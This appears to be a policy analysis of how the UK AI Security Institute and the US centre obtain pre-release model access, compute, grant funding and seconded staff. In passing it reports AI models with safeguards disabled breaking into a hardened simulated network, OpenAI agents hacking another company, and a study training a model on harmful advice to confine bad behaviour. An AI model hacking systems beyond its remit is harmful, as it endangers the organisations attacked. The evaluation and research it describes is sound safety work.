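Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK institute first. The Financial Times first reported this about a week later. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the FT's sources said that comparable American organisations had received the model, and British officials feared a protectionist turn among US companies. This was apparently the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, though doubts about OpenAI's early conduct and the Gemini dispute make that hard to check.

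The Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic. Its spokesperson told ITPro that the institute continued to work with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release "only last week". OpenAI therefore shared its most powerful model with the institute in roughly the same week that Anthropic, also an American developer, did not share its own.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, gave the fullest official account in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter. De Zoete confirmed the test of GPT-6 Astra and wrote that Anthropic had "made clear" at release that no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute spoke daily with industry partners, including Anthropic.

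In his own testy letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained only that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting. He did not mention Mythos 5.1, so either he raised the model separately or de Zoete brought it up himself.

De Zoete's explanation is accurate as far as it goes, since Anthropic's announcement said that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model. But Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after the government's review, and the institute had still been able to test it. A limit on customers therefore need not exclude a government tester. Nor does the sensitivity of the model settle the matter, because OpenAI has let the institute test GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards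 switched off. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. (The institute had published awkward findings about Mythos 5 a few weeks earlier, which invites a suspicion of retaliation.)

Without access to Mythos 5.1, the institute could still attack the safeguards of Fable 5.1, the same underlying model, as soon as it went on sale to the public. But TechSpot notes that Fable 5.1 blocks some high-risk work in cybersecurity and scientific research, so it could not replace a version with reduced safeguards. Testing after release also comes too late for the developer to fix a weakness before customers have the product.

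Outsiders disagreed about how much missing one model mattered. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called it a "worrying precedent" and said the UK institute had more capacity than its US counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, expected more refusals. In his view, Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and a British-led network of testers with early access to American models may look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The Next Web suggested judging whether this was an exception or a policy by whether the institute received Anthropic's next frontier model before release.

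### The request that American agencies test first

The next launches came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity, and notes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not answer reporters' questions on the record.

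An unnamed senior official defended the request, telling Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing a new model with partners and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That fits the June executive order, which allows the US government to see a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. There is also a reasonable case for the request, since a model that can find holes in software may find them in American government networks, and officials would want to patch those before anyone else, including allies, had the model.

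The official's claim is harder to reconcile with the case of GPT-6 Astra, which the UK institute tested before release only weeks earlier. American agencies may have finished testing Astra by then, with the UK institute going second. In that case, the policy sets an order of testing and does not necessarily exclude the institute. Going second is still a serious disadvantage when a pre-release test may last only a week. If the American agencies use the whole period before launch, the UK institute gets the model no earlier than the public does.

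It is also uncertain whether the request caused the loss of access to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* treats it as the cause. The timing is plausible if the policy applied to every new model, but the reports do not date the request and appeared more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out. In its announcement, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access, including to international partners, which suggests that the government had some say from the start.

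The White House and the developers therefore shared control over access. OpenAI or Anthropic could in principle have refused the White House's request, but Anthropic had good reason to treat it as more than a request, because a government order that summer had stopped worldwide sales of two of its models for more than two weeks. The institute had no comparable leverage over either company. Its spokesperson said it would keep working with the US and the developers, and ministers raised the matter with Washington.

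### The reversal of October and what followed

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account carried by the Straits Times, noted that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions. Narayan, by then Britain's AI minister, provided confirmation in a speech on 12 October, saying that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

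That example proves less than it seems to, because Gemini belongs to Google and the reported request was addressed to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the announcement did not specify all the models under evaluation, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Without confirming that loss, the government can't say very clearly that access has been restored.

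The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was confident that the institute could test the newest models, but warned that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His warning seems right, because the administration changed its mind in September or earlier, and again in October, without publishing a rule either time.

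Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that access returned after 17 days. They appear to count from Politico's report of 24 September to the Telegraph's of 11 October. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days from the model's release, and possibly much longer, because it is unclear whether the institute has ever received it.

The institute's access to OpenAI's models has continued. On 1 December the institute announced that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built to resist attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards were disabled, so the institute had more access than a customer would. The institute plans to run the test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI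 models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Whether Anthropic's models are included would help show how far the October reversal went.

### Compulsory access in the European Union

The European Union can legally require developers to give it access to their models, whereas the UK institute has to ask. The AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, powers over general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Under Article 91 the Commission can require a developer to supply documents and information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a danger on the scale of the whole European market. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can demand access through an API or other technical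 means, including access to source code. If a developer refuses, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It does not appear to have used Article 92 so far, and Europe's recent experience suggests that officials still prefer to negotiate. The Next Web reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks and still did not have Mythos 5.1. ENISA is separate from the AI Office and cannot use Article 92 itself. Although the EU has compulsory powers, ENISA got Mythos 5 later than a British institute that has none.

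Compulsion might not have worked much better in the 2026 cases. The Act mainly governs models that developers place on the European market, so it may not secure access to an unreleased model. Anthropic could also argue that the Act did not cover Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations could use. The AI Office could fairly reply that Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model and is widely available.

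Compulsion may also make developers less forthcoming. RUSI reports that they are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. The UK institute's best-documented tests depended on help that is hard to require by law, such as special configurations and weekly meetings with a developer's engineers. The institute seems keen to keep developers' goodwill. On the day Narayan announced that access was back, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) assured developers that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

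Ed Newton-Rex, a British campaigner on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 report by saying that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A few days before the report, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), was prompted by OpenAI agents hacking another company, not by any refusal to share a model.

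A British law requiring access would have been most useful in 2024, when developers were slow to provide it and no other government was blocking it. It would have been much less useful in June 2026, because a company ordered by the United States to cut off foreigners and by Britain to give them access would have had to break one of the orders, and a developer based in the United States would almost certainly have broken the British one.

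## Computing power from public supercomputers, cloud firms and developers

When an institute tests a closed model, the model usually runs on the developer's computers. If an institute has a copy of a model's weights and wants to run or alter the model itself, it needs its own or rented processors. The British government has guaranteed its institute a share of the national AI supercomputers for this. The US centre doesn't appear to have anything similar.

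### What the institutes use compute for

An institute reaches a closed model through an API, which lets its software send prompts to the developer's machines and receive answers. The institute needs only ordinary servers of its own to run the test software, store the answers and, in a hacking test, host the simulated network under attack. Developers meter and price the institute's use of the model in tokens, which are fragments of words.

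Running an evaluation can cost little. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, CAISI (2026) set a budget of a million tokens, weighted by a formula, apparently for each of 285 hacking challenges. At $4.50 per million output tokens, the list price of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, one full run would cost roughly $1,300 at most. But larger models generally cost more per token, and testers repeat their runs, so a long series of tests could cost many times as much.

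To run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, an institute needs powerful processors. The US centre ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud-based NVIDIA H200 and B200 GPUs. It could have bought access from DeepSeek for $3.48 per million output tokens, but its test questions would then have passed through the company's computers, and two of its benchmarks were supposed to stay private. Running the model itself also let the centre make sure that nobody changed the model during testing. But a tester who sets a model up badly may underestimate its abilities. To check for this, the centre reran a science test and reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported.

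The centre had tested earlier DeepSeek models in the same way in 2025. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* suggests that the centre ran every model in that comparison from its weights, but it can't have done so for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose weights are not public.

Training experiments need the most computing power. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to teach an open NVIDIA model to confine bad behaviour to a specially marked context. The model had 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. Loading a model of that size takes about 240 gigabytes of memory, at two bytes per number. Training all of it takes roughly eight times as much, by a common rule of thumb, because the computer must also track how each number is changing. The researchers trained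 it on 600 million tokens of text, 200,000 conversations and then examples of harmful advice. They repeated the process with different texts and found that the technique worked at 120 billion parameters but not reliably in models of 30 billion and 550 billion. A single training run would not have shown this, which is why such research uses so much compute.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's answers from the numbers inside it, also needs more than an ordinary API. Both kinds of work generally require the model's weights, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have given an institute the weights of a closed model. A supercomputer therefore lets an institute learn a great deal more about open models, but helps much less with Claude or GPT.

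### The AI Research Resource

The UK institute's public computing comes from the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which began as two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,448 NVIDIA GPUs and ranked eleventh in the world in November 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Dawn has 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. By August 2026, a UKRI call for applications, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, offered time on Isambard-AI and a machine called Zenith but did not mention Dawn. It is unclear how much the institute has used Dawn.

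Taxpayers fund Isambard-AI separately from the institute's budget. DSIT paid for it through UKRI, the national research funding agency, according to BriCS (2025), the university centre that runs the machine. While the institute was part of DSIT, one department funded both. If responsibility for the supercomputers does not move to the Cabinet Office with the institute, the institute will depend on another department for its computing.

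Isambard-AI's designers planned for the institute's use from early on. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) explains that the machine had to give academics convenient access while also supporting the institute's mission, which required stricter rules on access and cybersecurity. Some uses had to follow the government's policy on classified information. Slides from April by STFC (2024), UKRI's council for large scientific facilities, list the institute separately from the schemes through which other researchers get time. Computer Weekly reported that when a small first phase with 168 GPUs opened that year, the AI minister, Jonathan Berry, named the institute among the organisations that would benefit.

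In July 2025, the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) formally guaranteed "dedicated compute access" to the institute and to the Sovereign AI Unit, a programme of up to £500 million that backs British AI companies. Each body decides how to use its own share. The government expects the institute to use its share for evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and analysing the risks of the most advanced systems. Because the guarantee is a policy of Keir Starmer's government and not a law, Burnham's government could revise it without going to Parliament.

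Other users have to compete for access. The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), a call for large scientific projects, gave applicants a month to submit proposals for independent panellists to judge. It covered fields such as nuclear fusion, medical research and quantum technology, but not AI safety. This process would also be too slow for an institute that gets a model five working days before launch.

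The roadmap also sets out plans to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, at a cost of over £1 billion, and to add rented cloud capacity. The supercomputers are intended mainly for training and other demanding work, while the cloud is expected to be particularly useful for inference, which means running finished models. Most evaluation is inference, so the institute's testers may gain more from the cloud capacity than from a bigger supercomputer.

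### How large the institute's share is

The government does not appear to have published the institute's allocation in GPU-hours, but awards to other users give some idea of the possible scale. If every chip in Isambard-AI ran all year, the machine would provide about 47.7 million GPU-hours. The smallest awards are up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, enough to keep four or five chips busy. The largest science projects can get 1.4 million over six or twelve months, according to Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. Each company that the Sovereign AI Unit backs can have up to 1 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That is about 2 per cent of what the machine could provide in a year. The institute's allocation could be smaller than one of these companies' or many times larger.

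ExCALIBUR (2024), a British supercomputing programme, estimated that renting the equivalent of Isambard-AI's main phase from Amazon would cost $578 million a year, so even a small share of that capacity would be expensive to replace.

The missing figure matters because others want the same processors. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that companies asked for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months, which is about seventeen months of Isambard-AI's full capacity. The unit responded in June 2026 by doubling the AIRR computing available to its start-ups. There is no sign that the institute lost time as a result, but outsiders could not tell if it had, because its guarantee has no published minimum.

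The institute's cloud contracts are also hard to find. The procurement notices that name it seem to be for services. One from DSIT offers £5 million for help with research and evaluations, and another is a short contract with Avella Security for security and programme support (DSIT, 2026). The institute very probably buys cloud computing, since much of its testing doesn't suit a shared supercomputer, but it may do so under a wider government contract that doesn't name it.

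The institute also gives some of its supercomputer time to outsiders, which makes it even harder to work out how much its own staff use. O'Brien and Young, for example, work at Geodesic Research, a separate research organisation. In their acknowledgements, O'Brien and colleagues thank the institute for access to Isambard, and OpenAI and Anthropic for API credits. One of their co-authors works at the institute and another at OpenAI.

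### The Alignment Project

The institute distributes company credits on a larger scale through the Alignment Project, a fund for research into making AI systems act as people intend. It launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists backers including public research bodies, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, philanthropies, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, and private investors were to provide venture capital to companies working on alignment.

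The new fund, worth roughly $20 million, was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of technical alignment and oversight projects, had spent about $12 million on them the year before. The British research agency ARIA, which also backs the Alignment Project, had a bigger programme of its own, at £59 million.

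In February 2026 the fund grew by £12 million, to £27 million. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the increase, and the rest came from Microsoft and others. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* also announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries.

It is only partly clear how much of the £27 million is cash.

| Backer | Published amount | Form |
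|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) | Grant |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million | Cloud credits |
| Anthropic | None | Computing resources, according to Transformer |
| Microsoft | None | "Funding", without further detail |
| Other public bodies, philanthropies and investors | No breakdown | Not specified |

The launch announcement does not specify whether the AWS credits were part of the original £15 million or additional to it. If they were part of it, the fund began with a little over £10 million in cash and had about £22 million by February, or less if Anthropic's and Microsoft's contributions were also in credits. It is somewhat more likely that the credits were additional. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million and "may also receive optional access to compute resources", which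 sounds like an addition to the grant. By August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* put the total awarded at over £27 million, or around £450,000 a project, which would be mostly cash if the credits are separate.

The money and credits go to grantees, not the institute, so the £27 million is not part of the institute's own resources. Grantees include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives might keep AI systems under control, and a Stanford group that wants to make training more predictable. The grants do not pay for testing unreleased models. The institute gains some influence over what the field studies, and probably some useful contacts, but its alignment team spends time advising grantees.

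The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute chose the projects, about one in thirteen of the more than 800 applications it received from 466 institutions. The institute assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, team strength and whether the results would be usable, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

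OpenAI wrote that its grant "does not create a new program or selection process, nor influence the existing process". The money would pay for more of the proposals that had already passed review. This is believable for the first round, because OpenAI and the institute announced the grant and the winners together, after the reviewers had finished, and another organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps to administer the money. OpenAI's contribution probably had more effect on how many proposals won than on which ones did. The assurance would be harder to rely on in a later round, when applicants and reviewers would know from the start who was paying. It also leaves open whether donors influence the wider research agenda.

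The fund also has an advisory board, whose members "will guide the direction and research focus" of the project, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The advisers include Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine, a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind, which is not a donor. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which won one of the 60 grants. In its announcement, the institute names him as LawZero's founder but does not mention that he advises the fund or whether he stayed out of the decision. The advisers may have had no part in choosing individual projects, but a public fund should make that clear when an adviser's organisation wins a grant.

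A second round was due to open in summer 2026. By August the project had closed applications and said on its website that a similar programme was "unlikely" that year. It gave no reason. The institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

### What the US centre owns, borrows and receives

The US centre does not seem to have published details of the computers it owns. It has used the commercial cloud, including to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, but did not name the provider or disclose who paid in that evaluation. The biggest cloud companies are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which build AI models or own stakes in other developers. Microsoft and Google also have testing agreements with the centre, so it could easily be renting processors from a company whose models it tests.

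The centre can't afford to rent many GPUs. ExCALIBUR used a 2024 list price of about $100 an hour for an Amazon server with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. At that rate, the centre's entire $10 million appropriation would buy 800,000 GPU-hours, less than a single British start-up can get on Isambard-AI. The government may pay much less than the list price, but the centre also has salaries to pay. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to write the centre into law, thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

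The closest American equivalent of AIRR would be the supercomputers at the Department of Energy's national laboratories, but no public agreement appears to give the centre time on them. In August 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it was joining the department's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, but through its centres for manufacturing and critical infrastructure. The laboratories may also have little computing time to spare. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has been vocal about a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity.

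Other agencies can lend the centre equipment through the taskforce that also supplies it with experts. Their help probably matters most for classified work. NIST announced that the agreements of May 2026 allow testing in classified environments, which requires computers cleared to hold secrets. The centre's official task is unclassified evaluation, so another agency probably owns those computers, but the announcement does not identify one.

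The centre has two other partnerships related to testing, though neither seems to bring it any processors. It is working with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, on how to evaluate AI systems that agencies might buy. Edwards reported that the centre also has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. If these methods work, they could help the centre keep its questions private when it tests a model remotely.

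Developers supply computing whenever they run an unreleased model for the centre, regardless of who pays. None seems to have announced a general grant of credits to the centre like those AWS announced for the Alignment Project and OpenAI and Anthropic announced for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says the centre has stopped publishing its research, so more recent evidence may be slow to appear.

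## Secondments and staff paid by other organisations

A person on secondment works for one organisation while still employed by another. The host directs their daily work, and the two organisations negotiate who pays. The secondee has to keep the host's secrets but usually expects to return to the home employer, which will have a large say in their career. Secondments can help an AI safety institute recruit a professor who would never give up a professorship to become a government official, but they also mean that someone employed elsewhere may be helping to test an unreleased model.

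Official guidance gives detailed terms for one of the routes that the British and American institutes offer, but very little information about most of the others.

| Route | Usual length | Who pays | Conflict-of-interest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan to the UK institute from another department | 12 to 24 months | The departments agree terms case by case | Not stated in job notices |
| Secondment to the UK institute from another employer | 12 to 24 months | Not stated in job notices | Not stated in job notices |
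| Assignment to the US centre from a university or non-profit | Up to two years, then up to two more | The centre pays all, some or none of the cost | Federal conflict-of-interest law |
| Guest researcher at the US centre | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Work by members of the US consortium | Not stated | Presumably the member organisation | Not stated |
| Evaluator lent by another US agency | Not stated | Presumably the lending agency | Federal conflict-of-interest law |

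### Loans and secondments to the UK institute

A job notice from the summer of 2024 shows how loans and secondments work in Britain. The AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, wanted a senior research scientist to lead work on making advanced AI safer. Civil servants could join only on loan from their own department, and staff of certain other public bodies only on secondment. Civil servants needed their department to agree to release them before they applied, so a manager who didn't want to lose them could block the move. The two departments and the civil servant would then settle the terms, including the civil servant's grade on return.

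The notice advertised a salary of £105,000 to £135,000 but did not state who would pay someone on loan. If the institute pays the full salary, the loan is barely an in-kind resource, because the institute gets someone who already knows how government works but saves no money.

The AI Safety Institute also invited applications from people who did not meet the civil service's nationality rules, and told them it might be able to second them from "either your current employer or a third party organisation". A third party need not have employed the applicant before, or want them back afterwards. It could put a foreign researcher on its payroll mainly so that the institute could borrow them, in which case the secondment would in effect be a way of hiring them.

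The job required at least four days a week for at least a year, which would leave an academic at most one day a week for a university post. A later notice, the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, says that pensions, leave and other benefits may differ for people who join on secondment, possibly because they stay in their home employer's schemes.

Neither notice includes a conflict-of-interest rule for secondees. Both require a criminal-record check and basic security screening, and the AI Security Institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check, but a person can pass all of these checks and still own shares in a developer. The later notice also refers applicants to the Civil Service Code, but a secondee from a university or company is not necessarily a civil servant. Any rule on what work they must avoid is probably in their individual secondment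 agreement.

The notices do not show whether an AI developer has ever seconded anyone to the institute. The 2024 offer to borrow people from their current employers did not exclude developers, but neither notice mentions a developer that has lent staff. The AI Safety Institute did advertise "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind" among its staff, but alumni, unlike secondees, have left their old employer.

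The distinction matters a lot in a testing team. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute unreleased safeguards and documents on how they worked. Both companies would very likely have objected if an engineer still employed by Google DeepMind had seen that material, and if that engineer had tested a Google model, people would have doubted the result. Secondees from developers would be easier to place in general research that doesn't involve any company's unreleased products.

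### Assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

In the United States, the main law on borrowing staff from outside the federal government is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA). It allows temporary assignments in both directions between federal agencies and certain other organisations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) lists these as state, local and tribal governments, universities, associations of public officials, federally funded research centres and some non-profits. Companies are not included, so OpenAI could not use the IPA to lend the US centre an engineer from its commercial business.

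This excludes many of the people the centre might want most. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) says Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security. It names the IPA as one of three especially promising ways to bring outside specialists into government in a crisis, but finds significant limitations in all three. The IPA is still useful because universities and research centres such as RAND and MITRE also have relevant experts.

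Although companies are excluded, a developer could fund a non-profit that lent staff to the centre. The non-profit would qualify if one of its main functions was to provide research, advice or similar services to governments or universities concerned with public management. To have an agency certify it, the non-profit would submit its founding documents, bylaws, proof of non-profit status and evidence of what it does. The Code of Federal Regulations does not require a list of donors. Such a loan would be hard to set up quickly, because the person must first have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the organisation that lends them.

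An assignment can last up to two years, and the parties can extend it by up to two more. After four continuous years, the person must return to the home employer for at least 12 months before another assignment. Either organisation can end the assignment at any time, with 30 days' notice "where possible". It also ends automatically if the person stops working for the home employer. A university can therefore recall a biologist in the middle of an evaluation, and she can't stay at the centre on the same terms by resigning from the university.

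The agency and the home employer negotiate how to split the cost, following principles in *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guidance page from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human-resources agency. The agency may pay all, some or none of the person's salary, benefits and travel. The organisation that benefits more from the assignment should normally pay the larger share, unless it can't afford to. When a university lends an expert to test AI models, the government probably benefits more and so should pay most of the cost, though a centre with $10 million a year could fairly claim that it can't afford to.

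The assignment can take the legal form of an appointment or a detail. In an appointment, the agency makes the person a temporary federal employee. In a detail, the person works for the agency but remains an employee of the university or non-profit. Agencies "virtually always" used details, according to *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* (Cusick, 2006), a memo by the then director of the Office of Government Ethics. Practice may have changed since then.

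A detail can bring a specialist into government without the specialist having to drop to a federal salary. If the agency assigns the person duties created for the project, the home employer keeps paying their existing salary, which Cusick notes is often more than federal employees get for similar work. If the agency instead puts the person in an established federal job that pays more than the home employer does, the agency must make up the difference.

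The host directs the work but can't give a borrowed expert all of a manager's powers. According to OPM, the expert may lead a project, assign tasks and set deadlines, but may not write a federal employee's annual performance rating or discipline anyone. For example, a professor on assignment could run the centre's biological testing while a permanent official formally managed the testers.

### Conflicts of interest under the IPA

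Most of the conflict-of-interest laws that bind federal employees also apply to people on IPA assignments, even if another organisation pays them. Under the most important rule, section 208 of the federal criminal code, a person on detail must not take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect the finances of their home employer or of any organisation with which they are negotiating a job. Someone from a university who was in talks to join OpenAI would therefore probably have to stay out of the centre's tests of OpenAI's next model.

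Agencies can waive the rule about the home employer, and Cusick reports that they disagreed about when to do so. Some let borrowed staff manage federal grants involving their own university, as long as the person had no past or future part in the funded work. Others refused because they thought borrowed staff would seem to owe their first loyalty to the home institution, which made it hard to dismiss the conflict as insubstantial.

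A detailee also can't represent anyone else before the federal government. A professor on loan may prepare a federal grant application for her university, but a colleague has to sign and submit it. Detailees must protect confidential government information. After they leave, they may never represent another party to the government in a specific matter, such as a contract, on which they personally did substantial work. That restriction doesn't stop them from taking a job with a developer.

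Federal employees may not normally accept a salary for their government work from anyone but the government, but the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) makes an exception for pay from a secondee's home employer.

These rules are fairly strict about money, but they have two weaknesses. First, the law attributes the home employer's financial interests to the detailee, but Cusick does not mention the interests of that employer's funders. If a developer funded most of a non-profit's work, that money could matter a great deal to a detailee from the non-profit without clearly triggering the rule. Second, a detailee whose duties were created for the project does not have to file a public financial report, though the agency may require a confidential one. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check whether a detailee has a stake in the companies whose models the centre tests.

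### Rob Reich's assignment

Reich's time at the US institute seems to have been such an arrangement. He described being on loan from Stanford at no cost to the government, which fits the IPA, though he did not name it. He joked that being free was one of his "chief qualifications" for the post. He recalled being about the fifth person to join, on the same day as Paul Christiano, who took charge of developing the tests.

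The money came from more than one source. Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor* attributes part of his leave to Scholars in Service, a university programme for academics who take public posts. Reich also used his sabbatical, which professors usually spend on their own research. He therefore gave up research time that no government account would show.

NIST's profile *Robert Reich* describes a senior adviser who would lead the institute's work with civil society organisations. He was not there to test models and by his own account had no technical training, so his case is weak evidence of how easily the institute could borrow a machine-learning engineer. Engineers have fewer sabbaticals, and their employers are often companies that the IPA excludes.

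The legal form of Reich's assignment is unclear. He spoke of outsiders becoming "legal full time employees" of the government, which sounds like an appointment. But Stanford paid his salary, which fits a detail better, and details were the normal practice when Cusick wrote. The difference matters little for conflicts of interest. Either way, Reich would have needed a waiver to help decide whether a Stanford laboratory got federal money. Because he was on full leave, he could have worked on a policy that affected universities in general, an exemption that a professor still teaching part time would not have had.

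Reich left after about nine months. He had seriously considered staying, but the institute's future was uncertain and he wanted to spend the rest of his sabbatical on other projects before returning to Stanford in September. The institute also had little to offer him if he stayed. OPM tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people on IPA assignments, because the programme is not meant to help them change careers.

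### Guest researchers and the consortium

NIST also lists "guest researcher arrangements" and collaborations with non-profits among the ways to work with the US centre, but does not explain the terms of either. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, a separate part of the agency, has a scheme that may be similar. Its research associates work alongside NIST scientists but receive their salary and benefits through a university or contractor. They are not federal employees, though those who are US citizens may later become federal employees.

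NIST prefers US citizens for these laboratory posts but encourages anyone qualified to apply. The centre itself employs only US citizens, according to its careers page. If it takes guest researchers on the laboratory's terms, it could bring in foreign specialists whom it can't employ, much as the UK institute can through secondments. But it may well keep them away from its more sensitive tests.

Much of the centre's outside help comes from organisations that do not lend it staff. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a federal laboratory and an outside organisation contribute to a joint research project. In a March 2026 table of the centre's partnerships, NIST grouped CRADAs with another kind of agreement. The partners in this group included METR, SecureBio, RAND, Carnegie Mellon University and the data company Scale AI. The table lists the benefits of these agreements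 as private benchmarks, company data on how AI is spreading, and the right to share benchmarks that the centre has improved, with no mention of staff.

A private benchmark can save the centre a lot of staff time. If SecureBio's biologists have already written and checked a set of questions about viruses, the centre doesn't need to borrow a biologist to write them, but it still needs someone who can interpret the answers.

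According to the same table, more than 290 organisations work with the centre through a single consortium. NIST renamed this the NIST AI Consortium in 2026 and reopened it to new members, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). Each member signs a CRADA. The consortium's six task groups include one on AI evaluation methods and another on chemical and biological security.

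Members presumably still pay and direct the employees they send to these groups, so these employees are closer to committee members than to secondees. Any organisation with relevant technical abilities can apply, and NIST accepts members in the order they submit complete letters. A developer could therefore help write the methods that government testers later use on its models. The other members would limit its influence, but ANSI describes no rule that would keep it out of this work.

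### Evaluators from other agencies

The US centre's most useful borrowed staff probably come from inside the government. In November 2024 the centre's predecessor set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group whose experts help with the centre's evaluations. The original members included the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories. Between them, these bodies employ experts in nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and computer hacking. The centre would struggle to hire these experts at any salary because many of them do secret work.

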